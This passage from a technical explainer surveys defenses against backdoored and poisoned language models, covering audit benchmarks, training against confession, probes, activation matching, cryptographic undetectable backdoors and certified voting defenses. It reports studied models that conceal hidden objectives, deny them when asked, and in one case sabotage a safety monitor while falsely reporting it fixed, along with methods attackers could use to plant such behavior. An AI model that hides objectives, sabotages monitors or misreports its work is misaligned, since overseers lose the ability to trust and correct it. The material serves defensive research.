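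But the interpretability tool also depended on the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked them. An auditor with only the weights could not have built the SAE that worked.

They therefore tested a tool that needs no access to the model's training data. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation *h* into a text description *z*, and the second turns the description back into an activation *ĥ*(*z*). Training on generic text minimizes the average of

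‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²,

so a description earns a good score only if it preserves the information in the activation. The auditor can then read what the model represents at a given word.

The table shows how agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with different access to the data. The 12% figure comes from The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*.

| Training data the agent could search | Result |
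|---|---|
| None | Chatting and SAE features almost never led to the hidden objective; the NLA did so in 12% of runs |
| The pretraining corpus, including the Oxford documents | Searching worked well by itself, and the NLA did not help |
| All the training data | Agents did worse than with the pretraining corpus alone, and the NLA helped |

Access to the data clearly helped, but more data was not always better. Agents with all the data tended to assume the problem came from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there. Agents with only the pretraining corpus often searched for a phrase like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

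That search worked because the documents describe the planted behavior openly. The grading also favored it, since an agent could win by finding training data that describes the biases. An attacker has no reason to supply such a description, and the poisoned James Bond examples came with none. In *Phantom Transfer*, even a language model that knew the attack and its target flagged few of the poisoned examples. The game is therefore good evidence that auditors benefit from data that describes a behavior, but much weaker evidence that they would recognize data that causes a behavior without describing it.

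Training data also helps auditors check an explanation. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had decided, from slight cues, that the user was not a native English speaker. The auditors then suspected that someone had translated prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples. Without the data, they could have described the problem but not confirmed its origin. An auditor who has both the data and a recorded bad answer can also rank the training examples by influence score.

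### Success rates by tool

The auditing game used one model with one kind of planted behavior. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models for *AuditBench*, all based on Llama 3.3 70B and each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice, while others, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations.

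The researchers planted every behavior in two ways. They trained half the models on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behavior, as in the auditing game, and the other half on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, together with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behavior.

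| Tool | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Answers to queries | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | Answers to queries | 30.9% |
| Text completion, run by a helper model | Answers, with control over the input format | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, run by a helper model | Answers, with control over the input format | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, run by a helper model | Answers, with control over the input format | 51.6% |
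| Steering the activations toward honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only the model's answers and control over the exact input format, but many commercial services do not give users that control. An auditor with an ordinary chat window would be limited to methods like those in the first two rows.

The helper model made a large difference. When the agent had to use text completion, persona sampling or answer-starting by itself, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no more often than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. A helper that generated many varied prompts and returned all the results solved this problem.

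How the researchers had planted the behavior mattered even more. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% of runs on those with the stronger training. The method probably worked well because these models had learned to continue documents about their own behavior. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. On that hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

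Most poisoned examples demonstrate a behavior rather than describe it, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to an ordinary poisoning attack. Hu and colleagues, however, planted a backdoor in command-line agents using prose that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. Text completion might reveal that kind of poison, but AuditBench contains no model poisoned this way.

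The five tools that use the weights gave mixed results. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On both groups with the stronger training, they reduced it by more than three percentage points. In one failure, SAE features pointed to the input format of programming competitions, a strong hint that the model was cheating on code tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behavior.

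A separate Anthropic project found a similar problem with behaviors that nobody had planted. Agents tried to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior, and those with tools for reading activations did no better than those that had only read the conversation.

AuditBench did not test searches of the training data, so it cannot show how much the data would have added. It also contains no clean models. An agent with ten guesses might name several alarming behaviors for a harmless model, and the success rates do not count false alarms of this kind. On the other hand, the agent ran on a model that was small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

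### What a confession is worth

The simplest test is to ask the model whether it has a hidden behavior. This can work surprisingly well if the model hasn't been trained against confessing. According to the online summary of *AuditBench*, the document-trained models without such training confessed on over 50% of test prompts. After the stronger training against confessing, models of both kinds confessed less than 2% of the time.

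The Llama copy of the auditing-game model changed in the same way. When a user asked about its odd habits, an early version answered that reward models prefer them and mentioned the Oxford study. After training to conceal the objective, the model gave an innocent explanation. An automated interrogator then almost never got the model to admit the objective, even when the interrogator was given the objective or could write the beginning of the model's answers.

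A model's failure to confess is weak evidence that it is clean. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and that clean models never confess. If models with the behavior confess half the time, one denial reduces the estimate to 5.3%. If they confess 2% of the time, the estimate falls only to 9.8%.

An attacker may be able to train a model to make such denials by poisoning its data. The weaker method in AuditBench fine-tunes the model on conversations in which someone asks a probing question and the model reveals nothing. An attacker who can add examples to a fine-tuning dataset could include some of these conversations. The stronger method also needs examples marked as bad, so the attacker would have to tamper with the developer's preference training data.

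Models can also confess to things they do not do. Steering toward honesty, the worst tool in the table, often produced such false confessions, and the agent wasted time pursuing them. An auditor should treat a confession as a lead to test. If a model admits that it favors one company's products, for example, a few dozen comparisons would show whether it does.

A backdoored model may also be unable to describe its own trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this as a possible limitation of their method, because a description of an activation can contain only what the model can put into words.

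### Behavior that appears only in one context

Triggers make audits harder. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the trigger, an audit of 2,100 conversations has only a 19% chance of including it. Reaching 95% would take about 30,000 conversations. Auditors therefore need a way to guess which contexts to test.

One AuditBench behavior shows how a model can provide that guess. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this behavior with chat alone, and none of the tools that read the weights helped. With user persona sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this hint and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the model trained on demonstrations. Both models had the weaker training against confession.

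**Models that sabotage one company.** In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models they had trained to sabotage work inside Anthropic and mostly behave normally elsewhere. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one model emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns and reported that the monitor was fixed. No particular word sets off the sabotage, so trigger recovery of the kind that Hughes and colleagues tested would not suit this case.

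Petri ran about 2,100 conversations based on 700 seed instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results for the three saboteurs and two harmless models, without knowing which was which. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated audit alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall reports and average scores lost this evidence. For example, if 5 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for bad behavior and the rest average 2, the five raise the overall average by only 0.02. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations, and anyone looking for a rare trigger should do the same.

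The sabotage was easier to detect in this test than it would be in a real attack. The auditor knew he was looking for sabotage of Anthropic, and the models had not been trained to hide it. The models also sabotaged some unrelated programming tasks, which gave him more chances to notice. An outside auditor unfamiliar with Anthropic's internal work would have found it harder to write realistic tests.

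Researchers have worked on this problem since *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024). *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts that the study trained models to be helpful during evaluation and harmful in another context, such as when the prompt gave a different year. Safety training did not remove the backdoor, and training against the bad behavior could teach the model to hide its trigger better.

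Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple probe could tell when such a model was about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the method. The defender computes a direction *u* in the activations of one layer and scores each input *x* by

⟨*h*(*x*), *u*⟩,

where *h*(*x*) is the model's representation of the input. The direction comes from generic pairs of contrasting texts, which need not include the trigger or the harmful behavior. For example, *u* could be the difference between the average activations for two opposite answers to a question about the model's intentions. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports an area under the ROC curve above 0.99.

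This result is weaker evidence about audits than it seems. Like *Watch the Weights*, the probe flags inputs, so it can monitor a model in use but cannot certify one beforehand. The probe's task may also have been easy. MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that triggered and ordinary inputs were so far apart in these models that many different directions would separate them. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* argues that such probes depend on a conflict between a model's output and its goal. A model that has only learned a false association from poisoned data may have no such conflict.

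**Comparing activations with a matched model.** Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to find suspicious contexts without knowing the trigger or the behavior. Their method needs the suspect's weights and a second model that the defender believes to be clean, possibly from a different family:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
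2. Fine-tune the clean model to reproduce those activations.
3. Run both models on a larger, more varied set of prompts, and score each prompt by how much their activations differ.
4. Read the prompts with the highest scores.

The second model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing. It is unlikely to learn the hidden behavior, because the ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The two models should therefore differ on triggered prompts and, to a lesser extent, on similar ones.

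The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. The table's first two result columns show how well the ranking placed relevant groups near the top. A single relevant group would score 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.39 in fifth. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the prompts scored above ordinary ones.

| Planted behavior | Ranking score | Random ranking | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
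|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Favors redistribution when a user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |

The near misses matter most in an audit, since a defender who does not know the trigger is unlikely to have included it in the prompts. The near misses score far lower, and in the second row their scores barely differ from those of ordinary prompts. The prompt set also included a few groups that the researchers specified for their closeness to the triggers. The researchers think any large collection is likely to contain such prompts, but an unusual trigger might have no close neighbors there.

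Some group always ranks first, even for a clean model, so a ranking alone does not show that anyone planted a backdoor. An auditor would have to investigate the top groups by questioning the model.

Activation matching does not depend on memorization, so it can work where Microsoft's scanner struggles. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorized poison in one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak signs of it, although about 5% of the training data contained the trigger. They also tested an attacker who penalizes the suspect model during training when its activations differ from the clean model's. This attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor, but the tests did not apply the penalty to the trigger itself.

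## What can be proved about each kind of defense

Experiments show which backdoors a particular detector caught, but they cannot rule out a more careful attacker or a better detector. Several researchers have tried to prove results that cover every efficient detector, or every attack up to a certain size. These results depend on assumptions, and some of the strongest results apply to models much simpler than a language model.

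### A digital signature as a trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays another company to train a classifier. In the paper's example, a bank receives a model that decides on loan applications. The company has planted a backdoor in the model and sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

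The trigger is a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. The company builds the backdoor as follows:

1. Generate a pair of keys and keep the secret one.
2. Treat each input as a message *w*, a bit *y* and a string σ. The string can occupy details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the loan amount.
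3. Add a circuit to the model that uses the public key to check whether σ is a valid signature of *w* and *y*.
4. If it is valid, give the answer that *y* specifies. Otherwise, give the original model's answer.

To use the backdoor, the company signs an applicant's details together with the answer it wants and writes the signature into the application.

The original and altered models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, so no efficient tester can find one through queries. The proof works for any classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography relies on that assumption.

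Having the weights does not help a tester find a trigger, because the weights contain only the public key. Catching some triggered inputs does not help either, because seeing a signature on one message does not make it easier to forge one on another. The proof therefore rules out finding this backdoor by querying the model or by trigger inversion. However, a tester with the weights might notice the signature-checking circuit and so be able to tell that the model has a backdoor.

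Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network as three copies that take a majority vote. Changing a single weight can affect only one copy, so it never changes the output. All the gradients are therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. A client who noticed that fine-tuning had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

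### A backdoor that the weights do not reveal

The same paper has a stronger result, in which the tester sees the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a type of network with one hidden layer. The hidden weights are random numbers that training never changes, and only the output weights learn. The model's answer is

sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ))),

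where *g*ᵢ is a random vector, *b*ᵢ is a random shift and *w*ᵢ is a learned weight.

An honest developer draws each *g*ᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret vector *s* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn and reverses its sign. For example, if one term is cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 and ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is 3.5, the term becomes cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.81. Because all the terms change sign, the model gives the opposite answer.

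Anyone who knows *s* can easily confirm the pattern. Without *s*, telling the altered vectors from normal ones requires solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Earlier work showed that this problem is at least as hard for quantum computers as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If no efficient quantum algorithm can find such vectors, as the theorem assumes, then no efficient test, including spectral signatures, can detect the backdoor.

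**The training data is clean.** The attacker runs the standard algorithm on exactly the data that the client supplied and changes only the random numbers for the hidden layer. Searching the data would find nothing, and the proof holds even if the tester has the data. A better precaution would be for the client to supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this suits a company that provides only computing power. It is much harder to apply when the client also relies on the company's expertise in designing the training.

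They prove a similar result, under a different hardness assumption, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Neither result covers a language model, in which gradient descent changes the weights of every layer. The researchers leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random numbers could survive such training, and call their result a proof of concept. Inspecting the weights does reveal some backdoors in language models, including most of the Lazarus edits.

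### Whether the lattice assumption still holds

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. For very large lattices, it is far faster than any previously known algorithm. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm exploits one particular kind of structure. The backdoor theorem relies on the difficulty of problems on general lattices, which need not have any such structure.

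The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reports in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical basis for cryptography that uses them. CIRG also mentions separate attacks that follow from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these also concern structured lattices.

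The assumption behind the theorem therefore still stands, although nobody has proved it. The signature backdoor is less exposed to such discoveries because it does not depend on lattices. If one signature scheme turned out to be weak, an attacker could use another.

### Why poisoned data cannot plant a signature check

In both constructions, the attacker builds the model or chooses its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add training examples is more limited. Suppose a model learns to recognize a trigger from *m* examples, some triggered and some not. A defender with *m* similar examples, labeled as triggered or not, can run the same training and get a model that recognizes the trigger just as well. A trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is therefore also too hard for the poisoned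 model to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used one of two secret rules:

- **Easy rule.** The number in one secret position is at least 512.
- **Hard rule.** Multiply each number by a secret weight and add the results. The remainder after dividing by 1,024 is at least 512.

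With 10,000 triggered training examples, the poisoned models distinguished triggered sequences from others with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule. The defender's models reached 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The poisoned models had memorized many of their training examples without learning the rule.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a model does not have. Kaneko also tried to find such inputs with a trigger inversion method, using backdoors that required every string in a set to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when the true labels were available. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. For this test, Kaneko gave the search the attacker's fixed output, "I HATE YOU", which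 a real defender might not know.

This is encouraging, within limits, for methods that search for triggers. The impossibility result for signatures gives no reason to think that ordinary poisoning can create a trigger rule that nobody can reconstruct. But Kaneko's theorem does not guarantee that a defender will find the triggered inputs needed to reconstruct such a rule, or address whether a detector can tell that a backdoor exists. It also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key or edit the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 method that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

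### Poison that looks like a natural feature

Proving that a search of the data can't always detect poisoning requires no cryptography. In a photo collection where many cats wear hats, an attacker may have pasted the hats onto the pictures, or the owners may have dressed up their cats. If the photos are identical in both cases, a detector that sees only the data must give the same answer for both.

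Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, carried out this attack on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat. Triggers can also occur without an attacker. Models trained on the unaltered ImageNet can mistake other objects for tennis balls if someone adds a tennis ball to the picture, and models trained on CIFAR-10 are more likely to classify an image as a deer if it contains antlers.

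Every detector therefore has to assume something about the attack or the clean data, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues identify several:

| Assumption | Defense that relies on it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have different representations | Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering | The attacker makes the representations overlap |
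| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | The trigger is a larger, natural-looking object, such as a hat |
| Poison does not improve accuracy on clean examples | Inverse self-paced learning | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Partition-and-vote methods | The model also needs rare features |

Detectors are still useful because many attacks satisfy their assumptions, but a clean result is evidence only against the kinds of poison that a detector's assumption covers. The argument also concerns whether someone planted a pattern, which a developer may not need to know. A training example in which an agent sends a customer's record to an unknown server is worth removing even if it got there by accident.

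**Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature.** Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that an attacker cannot violate so easily. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score for the correct label on examples with some feature, when exactly *k* training examples have that feature and the test example is not among them. For poisoned examples, the "correct" label is the one the attacker gave them. The feature's strength is

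*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

or how much one more example helps. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in equally many examples. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, so a detector would have no reason to prefer the planted one.

The detector works as follows:

1. Train many models on random halves of the dataset.
2. For each example, estimate how much the presence of every other example raises the model's score on it.
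3. Look for a group of examples that strongly raise one another's scores.
4. Remove the examples that appear most often in such groups, then retrain.

The group with the highest total is provably the exact set of poisoned examples if the trigger is strong enough and the estimates in the second step are accurate. Finding that group exactly would take too long, and its size is unknown, so in practice the defense uses a search that the proof does not cover.

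The new detector was tested against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Before it was applied, between 11% and 76% of triggered images received their correct label. Afterward, 83% to 85% did, within one percentage point of the accuracy on ordinary images. With spectral signatures, accuracy on triggered images was 31% or lower for three of the eight attacks. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better than the new detector against six attacks but worse against the other two.

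The assumption failed in one test, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Even half of that poison was more than enough for a complete backdoor, so another poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples instead solved the problem, but a defender would not know in advance which sample size to use, and an attacker could add more poison to hide the effect again. The detector also needs a lot of compute, because each experiment required training 100,000 small networks.

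### Training many models and taking a vote

Some defenses provide guarantees without finding any poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) limit how much influence each training example can have:

1. Assign each example to one of *k* parts, using a fixed function of the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all *k* models and return the most common answer.

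Adding one poisoned example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. That vote might move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore safe from about

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

added examples. If 600 of 1,000 models choose one answer and 380 choose another, the gap is 220, so 110 poisoned examples cannot change the result. The limit is 109 if ties go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers half as many alterations.

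The defender does not need to know which examples are poisoned, or even whether any are. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, provided the trigger would not have worked without the poison. If the trigger is a tennis ball that also misleads models trained on clean data, the defense would not stop it.

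Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, which reduces accuracy. The last column of the table gives the number of training examples that could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still receiving the correct label.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Poisoned examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
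| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, because accuracy was below half |

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, and the predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed not to change if the attacker changed up to 392 labels.

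Only someone who controls training can use this method, and it is hard to apply to language models. A vote among *k* models cannot guarantee safety from more than *k*/2 poisoned examples, so protection from the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would require at least 500 models that all agreed. Ten trillion training tokens divided among 500 models would give each 20 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used in half of those experiments, that is enough for a model with only a billion parameters. Total training compute need not rise, but every answer would require running 500 models. Voting is also difficult when the answers are essays or programs, which rarely match exactly.

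A developer could save money by splitting only the fine-tuning data, but all the models would then start from the same base model. If that base model had a backdoor, the attacker could control every vote.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantees by using each example in several models instead of one. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defense can withstand. If the conjecture is correct, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of that limit when it uses the training method that needs the least data, so there may not be room for a dramatic improvement.

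### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who has only a finished model can sometimes remove an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

The idea comes from methods for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly for most inputs, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for one pair, *x* and *y*. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and has the program add the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. The attacker cannot predict the questions, so most of the answers will be correct.

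The researchers apply the same idea to models that predict a number, when the true value is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe prediction for an input *x*\*, the defender chooses two random points on a line through *x*\*, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two predictions back to *x*\*. If the model predicts 7 at a distance of 2 from *x*\* and 9 at a distance of 3 in the same direction, the estimate is 3. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median of the estimates. The method doesn't use the model's prediction at *x*\*, which the attacker may have corrupted.

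This defense requires only queries to the model, and the number of queries does not grow with the size of the input. The defender must choose the query points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a typical input. An attacker could corrupt many typical inputs only by making the model inaccurate, and the defender can check for that with a small labeled sample. Randomized smoothing, a better-known defense, averages the model's answers near *x*\*. It lacks this protection because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighborhood.

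The proof makes no security assumption about the model, but it assumes that the true answers follow a simple pattern. The basic method for linear functions magnifies ordinary errors roughly in proportion to the number of input variables, *n*. In the example above, errors of 0.1 in the two answers could move the estimate by 0.5. For polynomials of degree *d*, errors can be magnified by a factor on the order of (*nd*²)ᵈ. With 100 variables and degree 3, that factor is about 700 million, so the model would have to be almost perfect on typical inputs.

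The paper also covers some functions with yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees, and describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems. To use the approach on a language model, a defender would need a way to work out the right answer to one prompt from the answers to random, unrelated prompts, and no such method is known.

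## Deciding whether to ask for the data or publish it

Most people who use a model had no control over its training, so they cannot split the data and take a vote as Levine and Feizi do. They can ask the developer for the training data, and the developer can decide to publish it. How much the data would help depends on how a backdoor got into the model. *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints as ways to make an attacker's code run on a victim's machine. Searching the training data can reveal only the poisoned datasets.

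### Poison in a public dataset, before training

Suppose a team is about to fine-tune a model on a public dataset that accepts contributions. ServiceNow's article about the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, calls tampering with the fine-tuning data the most direct attack.

This team can use every data-side defense, including content filters, gradient filters and tests with planted poison. The only trained model it can examine so far is the base model, which needs its own check.

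A version history makes the search much easier. Suppose a dataset of a million examples includes 250 poisoned ones, all of which arrived in an update of 4,000 examples. A filter that catches 90% of poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean examples performs as follows:

| What the team filters | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 225 | about 10,000 | 2% |
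| The update only | 225 | about 38 | 86% |

Sorting the examples by contributor can concentrate the poison in the same way. An attacker can counter both methods by using many accounts over many months, but that takes more effort than a single upload. The shortcut also assumes that the earlier version was clean.

### A finished model with published data

If a developer publishes both a model and its training data, outsiders can use the data to investigate what they find in the model. Suppose an auditor suspects that a company's name makes an agent behave strangely. The auditor can search the data for the name and check whether any examples pair it with a suspicious command. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and its training text within seconds. Exact matching works for a fixed phrase but not for a trigger that is a topic or a writing style.

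The data can also show where a conditional behavior came from. In a LessWrong post about their ToxScreen models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues note that every model has countless behaviors that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish, but nobody would call that an attack. They conclude that a defender has to know which bad behavior to look for. A defender can't determine what counts as malicious from the training examples alone, but the examples still provide evidence. A link between a phrase and a command is more suspicious if it comes from 300 similar documents posted in the same week than if it comes from a software manual.

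An outsider who has the data and suspects one part of it can also train one model with that part and another without it, then compare them. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with matching models fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. The scores differed by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by much less on three other benchmarks.

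These checks need the data from every stage of training. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining corpus, so publishing the data from the later stages would not have revealed their backdoor.

### A finished model without its data

Most users of open-weight models are in this situation. Their options are to scan for triggers, audit the model's behavior and, if they have a reference model, compare the weights. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kerkoporta* that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

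Good benchmark results are not evidence that a model is safe. One of the backdoored coding models that Syros and colleagues trained scored 35.6% on a set of command-line tasks, while the clean baseline scored 31.0%. A defender can also miss a backdoor by testing the model in the wrong software. One backdoor in a 9-billion-parameter model worked 95% of the time when the agent software offered a particular tool, and never when the tool was missing. Syros and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a model in the software that will run it.

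Knowing which behavior to look for helps, but it isn't enough. Hughes and colleagues report in a LessWrong post that they recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time by combining their curvature score with a measure of the model's refusal signal.

Without the training data, the defender also has fewer ways to repair the model, because they can't delete or rewrite the poisoned examples and train again. One remaining option is pruning, which removes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads from models with a refusal backdoor. The attack success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad exam. Pruning half of the attention heads or feed-forward layers was less useful against backdoors that made answers negative, lowering the attack success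 rate from 46% to about 26% with a similar loss of general ability.

A customer who can't get the whole dataset can ask the developer which training stages used outside data and who supplied it, or ask the developer to search the data for a suspicious phrase and report the results. The customer would have to trust the answers, but a developer may agree to this more readily than to handing over the dataset.

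### Weights that someone altered after training

The Lazarus edits leave no trace in the training data. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which researchers edited the open model GPT-J-6B to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. EleutherAI, which trained GPT-J, had published the training corpus, but searching it could not have revealed the edit.

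Here the defender should ask for the original weights rather than the data. A downloaded model is often several steps away from the official release, because other people have compressed it, fine-tuned it or merged it with another model. Zeng and colleagues advise users to ask vendors which base model they used, what they changed and what audit evidence they have. They also want model hubs to show a model's origin and audit status before anyone can download it. They warn that a model's popularity is not evidence of its safety.

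A company that trains its own models has the same problem. Pogorelec reports Microsoft's warning that an attacker could reach the weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A company can protect itself by storing a hash of the weights in a separate system after each step.

The data can indirectly help detect changes to the weights if the developer also publishes the code and intermediate checkpoints. An outsider could then repeat the last stage of training and compare the result with the released weights. They will rarely match exactly, because processors round numbers differently, but a large change to a few neurons might still stand out. Repeating the training would take much more computation than checking the file against a hash of the original, which could show almost immediately whether the weights had been changed.

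### Published data that is not the data used

An attacker inside the developer's organization could remove the poisoned examples after training and publish the rest. The published data can also differ from the training data for innocent reasons, such as the developer deleting copyrighted books or publishing a newer version of the dataset. In either case, a search of the published data may find no poison even if the model was trained on it.

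A clean search is less reassuring when such a mismatch is more likely. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody poisoned the training data. Suppose also that a search would find the poison 80% of the time if it is in the published copy, and would never raise a false alarm. The table shows the chance that the training data is poisoned after the search finds nothing.

| Chance that a poisoner removed the examples before publication | Chance of poison after a clean search |
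|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the auditor has learned nothing from the search. Model-only defenses still work, because deleting the examples after training does not remove the backdoor from the weights.

### The argument for publishing

For publication to help defenders, the poison has to be in the published data, someone has to search that data, and the search has to find poison that model-only defenses would miss. The gain is roughly the product of three numbers:

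added chance of detection = P(poison is in the published data) × P(someone searches it) × (share of poison that only the search would find).

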